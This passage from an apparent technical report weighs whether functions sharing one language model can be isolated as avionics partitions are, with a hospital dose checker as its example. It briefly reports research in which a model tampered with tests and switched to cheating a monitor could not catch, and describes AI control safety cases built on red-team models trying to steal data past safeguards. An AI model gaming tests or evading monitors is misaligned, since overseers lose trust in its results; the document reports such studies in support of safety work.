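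The second experiment used a more realistic task, isolating biology in a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues found that the model performed like an ordinary one with about 5% less training on general topics, and like one with 38% less on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry. On these neighbouring subjects, leaving only the biology articles out of the training data had the same effect as 7% less training, and leaving out the neighbouring articles too had the same effect as 67% less.

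The model also learns the isolated subject less well. With the reserved weights still in place, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model given 85% less training, because biology training could change so few weights. Looser masks improved this considerably, but they let biology training change more of the shared weights. A hospital would likewise have to choose between a marketing writer that produces poor newsletters and one whose training changes weights that the dose checker uses.

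Removed knowledge can return if someone trains the model on the subject again. The biology model needed 350 training steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, to regain an ordinary model's performance. A model never trained on the biology articles or the neighbouring ones also needed 350. After RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model, recovery took only 50 steps. So selective gradient masking resists retraining nearly as well as never having taught the subject, though part of the delay may reflect the biology model's slightly weaker general performance.

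### Newer forms of gradient masking

In 2026, Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects with GRAM. Each layer has a large core and one small module per subject. Text about virology always trains the virology module and also trains the core with a fixed probability, which was 50% in their test on a model with 800 million parameters. They score a model by comparing it with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 1 means the two perform equally well, and 0.6 means the model performs as well as the ordinary one did after 60% of its training.

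When only half the text had labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack. Filtering and LoRA adapters both scored 0.85, because they treated unlabelled text as general text and learned the subjects from it. GRAM provided five combinations of subjects from one training run, while filtering needed five runs. Its results stayed close to filtering's in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But GRAM does not stop training for one function from changing another, because the core learns from about half of each subject's text. It was designed for a different goal, which was to let an operator withhold a subject.

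A smaller experiment on children's stories shows that switching off a module may withhold little. Roland and colleagues treated four of 48 story topics as separate subjects. GRAM scored 0.77 on topics whose modules were off, and 0.86 after brief retraining. But models that had never seen stories on these topics scored 0.78, because the other stories had taught them most of what they needed. Similarly, a dose checker that writes clear English can produce something like a newsletter, however its weights are arranged.

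Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used masks to isolate cheating. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on number puzzles that it could pass by tampering with the tests, and a monitor recognised only one way of tampering. When they penalised the cheating the monitor caught, the model learned another way to cheat and used it on about 26% of attempts. When they instead let flagged attempts train only a removable adapter, removing the adapter almost eliminated cheating. The masks therefore work in a larger model and with an imperfect monitor, but this evidence concerns one unwanted behaviour rather than two functions that the operator wants to keep.

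### Why a mixture of experts is not a set of partitions

In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router chooses experts separately for each token, and training encourages it to use them all about equally. The experts tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, which both the dose checker and the marketing writer need, so the router is unlikely to give each function its own experts.

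*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) measures how well a model performs when it keeps only the experts that matter most for a subject such as mathematics or health. The paper's ordinary model had 128 experts and used eight for each token. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered its scores by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth lowered them by 15.

They then changed the training so that all tokens in a document had to use experts from the same pool. A document about medicine might use one set of 32 experts, and a computer program another. The resulting model, EMO, lost 1 point when run with only a quarter of its experts and 3 points with an eighth. Its experts specialised in subjects, even though nobody had labelled the documents.

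These tests measure whether the chosen experts are enough for a subject, but not whether the other experts perform poorly on it. The hospital would need to know both if it wanted to keep newsletters out of the dose checker. Different documents can also use overlapping pools of experts, and all documents train the same attention weights and one expert that is always active. EMO reduces the resources needed to run part of a model, but training for one function still changes another.

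### Experts trained separately

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) train each organisation's part of a model separately. They start with a public 7-billion-parameter model. Each organisation receives a copy, adds one expert and trains it on its own data, while the public expert and the attention weights stay frozen. Because every new expert learns to work alongside the same public model, the experts can later run together without joint training. When the experts were not trained alongside this shared model, the combined model's average score on a set of standard tests fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

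The router is also made of separate parts. For each token with activations x, expert i receives the score

r_i · x + b_i,

where its owner learns r_i, and b_i is a negative number that makes the new expert slightly less likely to win. The experts with the highest scores process the token. To remove an expert, the operator deletes its weights and its r_i. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed an expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

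Adding an expert can still affect another function through the router. Suppose each token goes to the two experts with the highest scores, and for the word "paracetamol" the public expert scores 2.0 and the dose expert 1.5. The hospital then adds a marketing expert, trained on newsletters about common medicines, which scores 1.8. The dose expert no longer processes that word, although its weights have not changed. The owners of the dose and marketing experts could not have foreseen this, because each trained their expert against only the public one.

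In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and solve problems step by step. Keeping the attention weights frozen gave poor results there. They therefore let each expert's training change the shared weights in its final stages, and averaged the different versions when they combined the experts. The scores changed as they added each expert:

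| Latest expert added | Mathematics | Code | Chat | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 11.8 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 43.4 | 69.5 |
| Code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 38.5 | 72.4 |
| Tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 38.7 | 94.0 |

By Rushby's standard, the experts interfere with each other, because the chat score fell by about 10 points in total and the safety score rose by more than 20 before the safety expert was added. Morrison and colleagues concluded that the experts do not interfere, because the mathematics and code scores remained nearly stable. Averaging the attention weights removes the guarantee, since adding an expert can then change weights that every function uses.

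An operator could restore the guarantee by using FlexOlmo's original design with an outside selector. Dose checks would use only the public expert and the dose expert, so the marketing expert could not compete for their tokens. As with adapters, the dose checker's output would then depend only on weights that the marketing team cannot change. But the checker would lose any help from the other experts.

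The separated experts still retain some of their training data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues gave their model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and recovered nearly the whole continuation for 0.7% of them. A hospital that trained a dose expert on patient records would need a separate privacy safeguard.

### The loss of shared learning

One objection to all these methods is that separation gives up some of the benefit of training the functions together. In the test of FlexOlmo with four datasets, the separated model scored 47.8 on average, while a model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but used twice as much computation. When the joint model was trained with the same amount of computation as the separated one, it scored 46.3, so separation did not lower the score in that comparison.

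Separation can even improve safety. Morrison and colleagues' combined model scored 49.1 overall, slightly below the 50.5 of a model they retrained from an earlier stage on all the data, but it scored higher on safety, with 94.0 against 90.4. They suggest that late training on mathematics and code had weakened what the retrained model learned earlier about refusing harmful requests.

Separation reduces performance much more when the functions have too little in common to build on. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix, an older design with a separate expert for each subject and no large shared core. On the children's stories, it scored only 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on the topics it was meant to keep. They attributed this to experts having to learn basic language separately, some from very little text. Selective gradient masking had its largest side effect on medicine and chemistry,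 which are close to the biology it isolated. Dose checking and writing about medicines are similarly close, so a hospital should expect a larger loss of performance than the average results suggest.

Adapters largely avoid this drawback because the functions were already trained together in the base model. However, the functions don't benefit from each other's later training. If the letter summariser's adapter learns a new abbreviation, the dose checker does not. The hospital can train the dose checker on the same examples and test it again. This takes longer, but the dose checker changes only when someone intends it to. The autopilot and autothrottle similarly needed to cooperate as separate functions through channels that the designers chose.

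This method keeps the shared learning because both functions use the same base, so they also share any mistakes in it. A hospital that wants the two functions to fail independently has to give up much more of this sharing.

### Which methods would justify separate verification

On an aircraft, an applicant who has shown robust partitioning may verify each application without running all the others. The table applies that idea and the three tests for shared models to the dose checker and the marketing writer. It assumes that the two functions have separate contexts.

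| Method | Can running the marketing writer affect the dose checker? | Can changing the marketing writer affect it? | Can the dose checker write newsletters? | Could the hospital verify the dose checker separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights or adapters, outside selector | Timing: yes. Answers: no, with suitable numerical routines | No, if the base, selector and server settings stay fixed | Yes, unless the base never learned to | Yes for answers; timing needs its own bound |
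| Gradient masking | Same | Yes, through unlabelled text or shared weights | Less well, and retraining can restore the ability | No |
| Separate experts, learned router | Same, if experts have room for every token | Yes, through the router and sometimes through averaged weights | Yes | No |
| Separate experts, outside selector | Same | No, if the shared weights stay frozen | Probably, using the public model | Yes for answers; timing needs its own bound |

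All four still need the numerical routines and queue limits of an ordinary shared model, because the functions run on the same processor.

With adapters and a trusted selector, the marketing writer's weights do not appear in the dose checker's calculation. Unlike a measurement, this argument for separation covers every prescription and every possible marketing adapter, including a badly trained one. It has the form of Rushby's second gold standard, so the hospital could test the dose checker once and keep the results when the marketing team updates its adapter.

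A leakage of 0.5% to 2% is much weaker evidence because Shilov and colleagues calculated it from the average loss over many Spanish stories, which does not limit how much any one answer can change. The hospital would therefore have to repeat the dose checker's tests after each round of training that used the masks.

Even with adapters, separate verification covers only the marketing writer's effect on the dose checker. The hospital must still show that the dose checker is good enough by itself. An adapter with 0.78% as many weights as the layer it modifies does little to limit what the base model might do with an unusual prescription.

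## Assigning functions when the shared model cannot be partitioned

An adapter prevents newsletter training from affecting the dose checker, but only if the base model stays fixed. Many organisations rent a model whose developer periodically retrains all its weights for all customers. A hospital using such a model cannot show that the functions are partitioned, so it has to decide which functions the model may perform at all. Aircraft designers face a similar problem with the shared platform, because every partition depends on it and none can contain its failure.

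### When the shared platform fails

A fault in the partitioning software can let any other software on the computer interfere with the flight controls. The FAA therefore advises that the partitioning software have at least the highest assurance level of any software it partitions. If one Level A function shares a computer with nine Level D functions, the operating system that separates them needs Level A.

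The same rule would apply to a hospital that relied on a model to separate the functions that share it. If the dose checker's prompt includes an instruction to ignore any advertising in a patient's notes, the model is acting as partitioning software, so it needs the dose checker's assurance level.

Even certified platforms have had serious faults. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) ordered operators of the Boeing 787 to switch the aircraft's electrical power off and on at intervals. The 787's common core system checks the age of messages on its data network so that the displays do not present old data as current. After 51 days of continuous power, this check could stop working without warning. If a network switch then also failed, both pilots could see the same wrong altitude or attitude. They could also see a wrong airspeed, with no sign of a failure,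 and lose the stall or overspeed warning.

The directive describes what could happen and reports no accident, but the FAA considered the risk serious enough to skip the usual public comment period. The remedy applied to 196 US aircraft and took one hour of labour per aircraft each time, at a cost of only $85.

This happened without any application breaking out of its partition. The pilots could not have found the error by comparing their displays, because both took their data from the same network. The age check, which should have caught the problem, was also part of the shared system.

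According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017), a fault that affected Airbus A350s in service could cause some avionics systems to lose contact with the network after 149 hours of continuous power. Operators reported effects ranging from the loss of a backup to the complete loss of a function hosted on the shared modules. EASA required a power reset on the ground at least every 149 hours. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1* (2018), which took effect in July 2019, allowed operators to stop the resets once they had installed new software. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0209R1* dealt with the same fault on the A380.

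Running several copies of the same software does not help with such faults, because every copy contains them. The 787's generator control units, which are separate from its shared computers, had a fault of this kind. In a 2015 directive, the US Department of Transportation warned that a software counter in these units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, and that all the units could then switch to a failsafe mode at the same time, cutting off all the aircraft's alternating current. The 248-day figure is consistent with a counter that counts hundredths of a second, which would reach 2^31 after about 248.6 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software.

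This was a common-mode fault, because units that start together will reach the same overflow together, however many there are.

### Safety nets

A safety net is a protection that designers add because they assume part of the system will misbehave. The FAA requires it to be independent of the source of the misbehaviour. A safety net may monitor the system, prevent a fault from having an effect, or help the aircraft recover.

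Suppose an autopilot runs on a multi-core processor. A second, much simpler processor receives the autopilot's commands and has its own measurement of the aircraft's pitch. If a command would raise the nose beyond a safe angle, the second processor disconnects the autopilot and alerts the pilots, who then fly manually. This works whether the bad command came from a design error, a corrupted memory cell or interference between cores. The applicant can therefore protect the aircraft against failures whose causes nobody has identified, which is useful when the manufacturer keeps the chip's internal design secret.

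This works because engineers can say in advance which commands are dangerous, and because the aircraft has a safe alternative to the autopilot. The monitor also has to get its information from outside the multi-core processor. If it relied on that processor for the pitch measurement, one fault could produce both a bad command and a false measurement that made the command look safe.

### Assuring the whole model to the highest level

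Without a partition, the hospital can develop every function that shares the model to the assurance level the dose checker requires. On the aviation scale, a failure that could kill a small number of people is usually classed as hazardous, which calls for Level B. Having a pharmacist check every prescription might justify a lower level, but only if the check is reliable.

In a conventional program, an engineer can trace the line of code that enforces a maximum dose to the requirement it implements, but nobody can point to a set of weights in a language model that only enforces that limit. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, lists this problem among the reasons existing standards do not fit machine learning. The two standards bodies formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a new standard.

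In August 2025 they presented a draft of the first issue of their standard. It covered only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation, and applicants could not use it for anything above Level C. The committee set these limits to keep the risks of a new technology low. It had received about 1,800 comments on an earlier ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. An analysis of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, was due in mid-2027.

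EASA was writing its own rules, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) described this work to a conference of civil aviation authorities in September. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to comments on its first proposal. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that generative AI, which includes language models, would be covered in a later extension.

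| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | AI covered |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft, due at the end of December | Fixed models trained on labelled examples, up to Level C |
| EASA's first proposed rules | Comments closed in March; no response yet | Supervised and unsupervised learning, in systems that assist or work with people |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Released for comment in June | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |

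Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, then to imitate examples of good answers, and then through reinforcement learning. Such a model falls outside the first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324, even for a Level C function. A manufacturer could still propose its own method to a regulator, but would have no agreed standard to follow. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, also found uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

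This choice would be unattractive to the hospital even if the standard were finished. The draft treats a group of models and the data processing they need as a single entity for assurance. If the dose checker and the marketing writer run on the same model, everything used to train that model, including the newsletters, belongs to the same assurance effort. The hospital could freeze one version of the model and test the dose checker thoroughly on it, but it would have to start again when the developer withdrew that version.

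EASA's approach also requires evidence that a system performs safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it may operate. A hospital can describe this domain for dose checking by listing the drugs, patients and record formats. The domain of a general model that accepts any text is much harder to describe.

### Giving each function a separate model

The hospital can instead run the dose checker and the marketing writer on separately trained models. Training for newsletters then cannot change dose checks, and if one model fails, the other keeps running. Using separate models is the simplest way to prevent interference between these two functions, but it costs more and gives up some shared learning, much as a federated aircraft carries more computers.

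Separate models are less useful when the hospital relies on one to catch the other's mistakes. Suppose two models check every prescription, and each misses one dangerous prescription in 1,000. Let p be the chance that the first model misses it, and let c be the chance that the second misses it too, given that the first has. The chance that both miss it is

p × c.

If the failures are independent, c is also 1/1,000, and both models miss one dangerous prescription in a million. If the second model fails in half the cases where the first does, c is 1/2, and both miss one in 2,000. In a hospital group with 10,000 dangerous prescriptions a year, a single model would miss about 10 a year, the correlated pair would miss five, and the independent pair would miss about one every 100 years.

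Two models can be this strongly correlated without having copied anything from each other. Suppose one dangerous prescription in 500 is hard to recognise, perhaps because the dose depends on an unusual combination of diseases. Each model misses half of the hard ones and none of the others, and within the hard group the failures are independent. Each model then misses

1/500 × 1/2 = 1/1,000,

and both miss

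1/500 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2,000.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general version of this argument in 1985, for programs that different teams write from the same specification. If q(x) is the chance that a program fails on input x, the chance that two programs both fail on a random input is the average of q(x)², which equals

p² + Var(q).

Here p is the average of q(x), and Var(q) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The product p² is correct only if every input is equally hard.

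In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They collected 27 programs that students at two universities had separately written to the same specification, and ran each one on a million inputs. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Language models share much more than these students did, since developers train them on overlapping text and sometimes on each other's output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match about a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture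 had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when both their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved.

The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both have failed, so it is not an estimate of c, which is how often the second model fails when the first has. The test questions were also general ones, on which models fail far more often than once in 1,000. But these results make it unreasonable to assume that two models fail independently just because they come from different companies.

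The hospital would have difficulty measuring the correlation. If it tested both models on 30,000 dangerous prescriptions, the first would miss about 30. Even if the second caught all 30, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence only that c is below about 10%, because zero failures in n trials gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n. The joint failure rate could then be as high as about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate expected if the models failed independently. To demonstrate a rate of one in a million directly, the hospital would need to test about three million dangerous prescriptions with no joint failure.

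Under ARP4754A, the aviation industry's guidance on developing aircraft systems, two independent items at Level C can sometimes support a function that would otherwise need Level B. The applicant has to show that the same development error is unlikely to affect both. This is hard to show for two language models but easier for a language model and a conventional program that compares the dose with a table, because the program's errors come from different causes.

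### Letting the model advise and checking its output

A conventional program can check a model's answers for danger. The hospital puts this checker in a real partition or on its own computer, develops it to the level the function needs, and lets it overrule the model. The checker can be very simple because it only has to recognise a dangerous answer, not find the best one.

Sha described an early version of this design for control systems in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller normally operates the machine, and a simple, well-tested controller stands by. Decision software calculates whether the simple controller could still recover from the machine's current state, and switches to it before recovery becomes impossible. Aviation uses the term run-time assurance for similar designs, and the standards body ASTM publishes a practice for them, F3269.

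For the dose checker, suppose the hospital's limit for a drug is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. A child who weighs 12 kg may receive

15 × 12 = 180 mg.

If a doctor misplaces a decimal point and prescribes 1,800 mg, the checker blocks the prescription regardless of the model's output. A person has to correct or confirm it before the pharmacy can supply the drug. The checker needs only a table of limits, a multiplication and a comparison, so engineers could trace every line to a requirement and test it thoroughly.

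The model is still useful for cases that the table does not cover. A dose of 150 mg is below the limit but may be dangerous for a child whose notes mention liver disease. Suppose that, of 1,000 dangerous prescriptions, 900 exceed a limit in the table and 100 are dangerous only because of something in the notes. A model that misses 2% of each group would miss 20 by itself. With the checker, the total falls to two. The hospital no longer has to trust the model for the 900, but it still depends on the model and the pharmacist for the other 100, so the model's remaining task is much smaller but still critical.

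The hospital can assess other functions by asking what a simple program could verify about their output:

| Function | What a simple program can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a dose from body weight | The whole calculation | Whether someone recorded the right weight |
| Booking an operating theatre | Whether the room and staff are free | Whether the operation is urgent enough |
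| Summarising a letter | Whether every drug and number in the summary appears in the letter | Whether the summary omits or distorts something important |
| Suggesting a diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis has a valid code | Whether it is right |
| Writing a newsletter | Whether it mentions a prescription drug | Whether it is misleading |

A function suits this design if someone can specify in advance what makes its output dangerous, the checker can get the facts it needs without the model, and there is a safe response when the check fails. Holding a prescription until a pharmacist reviews it is usually safe, but in an emergency the delay may be as harmful as a wrong dose.

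Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommended this kind of design in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 25 years after Rushby's study of partitioning. They argued that engineers must thoroughly understand any critical component, which they considered infeasible for machine learning. They therefore wanted designers to trust the learned parts as little as possible and guard them with simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure in the conventional way. They contrasted this with the "trustworthy" approach, which tries to assure the learned parts themselves.

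They also identified the main weakness of such guards. A guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are and may need machine learning to find out. The hospital has the same problem if a child's weight appears only in a doctor's free-text notes. If a language model extracts the weight and misreads 12 kg as 72 kg, the checker calculates a limit of 1,080 mg, six times the correct maximum. The hospital can avoid this by having nurses enter the weight in a separate field. For guards that cannot avoid machine learning, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested using diverse components and several layers of defence, and concluded that designers need both approaches.

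EASA takes a compatible view of the AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on the output without such a check. EASA presents this approach as proportionate to risk. Most of the functions in the table do not meet the condition for avoiding qualification because their output is not fully verified. For example, a program that checks only the drug names in a summary does not verify the rest of it.

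### Keeping critical functions off the model

The most cautious choice is to run only low-criticality functions on the shared model. The marketing writer, a tool for drafting job advertisements and a translator for the canteen menu can interfere with each other without endangering a patient. Similarly, the FAA's guidance on multi-core processors does not apply when everything on the processor is at Level D or E.

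The hospital has to judge each function's criticality by how people use its output. A letter summariser may start as a convenience for doctors who also read the full letter. After a year of good summaries, some doctors may stop reading the letters, and an omitted allergy can then kill a patient. The function has become more critical even though the software is the same. The hospital would therefore need to keep monitoring how staff use each function. An aircraft manufacturer can do this more easily because it also writes the crew's procedures.

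Several minor failures can also be serious when they happen together. If one model performs 30 administrative functions, an outage or a bad update can disrupt all of them at once. Staff who are rebooking appointments and writing letters by hand have less time for patients. Aircraft safety assessments consider the combined effect of losing several functions from a single cause, because each loss adds to the pilots' workload. The hospital should therefore rate the loss of the whole model separately, and it may decide to keep some functions off it.

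This choice does not solve the dose-checking problem, because the dose checker still has to run on something. It may be best to use the conventional checker alone and accept that it misses dangers mentioned only in the notes. If the model would have caught some of these, leaving it out would also lead to patient deaths. Running the model beside the checker in an advisory role is safer, provided that pharmacists do not become less careful because of it.

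### What a safety case has to cover

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. With robust partitioning, the case for an aircraft function can focus on that function, the platform and the messages between them. It does not need to describe the other applications, because the evidence for the platform covers whatever they might do.

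Without a partition, the safety case for the dose checker has to cover everything that could change how the model checks doses. This includes the training data for every other function, every update, and any ability the model has that an unusual prescription might trigger. The safety case can no longer leave out the marketing team's work on the grounds that it only improved the style of the newsletters.

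The extra review effort grows quickly with the number of functions. If five partitioned functions each receive four updates a year, the hospital reviews 20 changes, each to a single function. On a shared model without partitions, each update could affect all five functions, so the hospital has 100 cases to review. Combining the updates into four releases would reduce this to 20 again, but every release would then contain changes for all five functions, and a regression would be harder to trace to its cause.

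AI developers already make some safety arguments about whole models. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. It judged the risk very low but not completely negligible, based on evidence about the model's goals and abilities and on the company's monitoring. Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

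These documents deal with catastrophic misuse or sabotage and barely cover ordinary errors in a narrow function. A hospital could not use them to show that its dose checker is accurate. They could support its claim that the model is unlikely to work deliberately against its users, but the hospital would need its own evidence for the rest of its case.

### Limiting what each function can do

Many engineers would object that a safety case does not need to explain the whole model if the hospital limits what each function can do. In this view, a model's output causes harm only through the tools, permissions and people that act on it. Let h(f, y) be the harm that function f can cause by producing output y in its actual setting. Whatever the model does, the harm from one output is at most

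the largest value of h(f, y) over all possible outputs y.

If this value is small, the hospital does not need to know how the weights work or what the last update changed, because the argument holds for every possible output. Robust partitioning similarly holds regardless of what another partition contains.

Limiting access works well for the marketing writer. If the writer cannot read patient records, send messages or run programs, the worst it can do is produce a bad newsletter, which an editor who reads every issue can discard. The hospital has to assure the software that enforces these limits, but that is far easier than assuring the model.

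Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) developed a more demanding version in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. Their example is an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might try to steal sensitive information. A test team builds models that try to do this, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. The safety case depends on whether the team's models were as capable as the real one could be, and whether the safeguards work as well in use as they did in the tests. The company does not have to show that the agent is trustworthy, but it would have to repeat the tests for a more capable model, which could invalidate the result.

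Limits on permissions are less useful for the dose checker because its most dangerous failure is failing to warn of an overdose, which removing permissions cannot prevent. The hospital can reduce the harm only by adding another protection that catches the overdose, such as the conventional checker or an attentive pharmacist. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. A pharmacist who has seen the model catch every error for months may stop looking for errors it misses.

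Limiting permissions is therefore a good substitute for partitioning when a function can cause harm only by doing something it should not, but a poor one when people depend on the function to notice or report a danger. In that case, the hospital has to assure the model or stop depending on the function.

The hospital also has to calculate the worst case from the permissions a function actually has. Suppose the same model helps programmers maintain the hospital's software, and its account can edit the table of dose limits. One mistaken edit could then disable the protection that made the dose checker acceptable. The hospital can prevent this by blocking that account from the table. The access-control software would then separate the model from a critical function, so under the FAA's rule for partitioning software it would need the same assurance level as the conventional checker.
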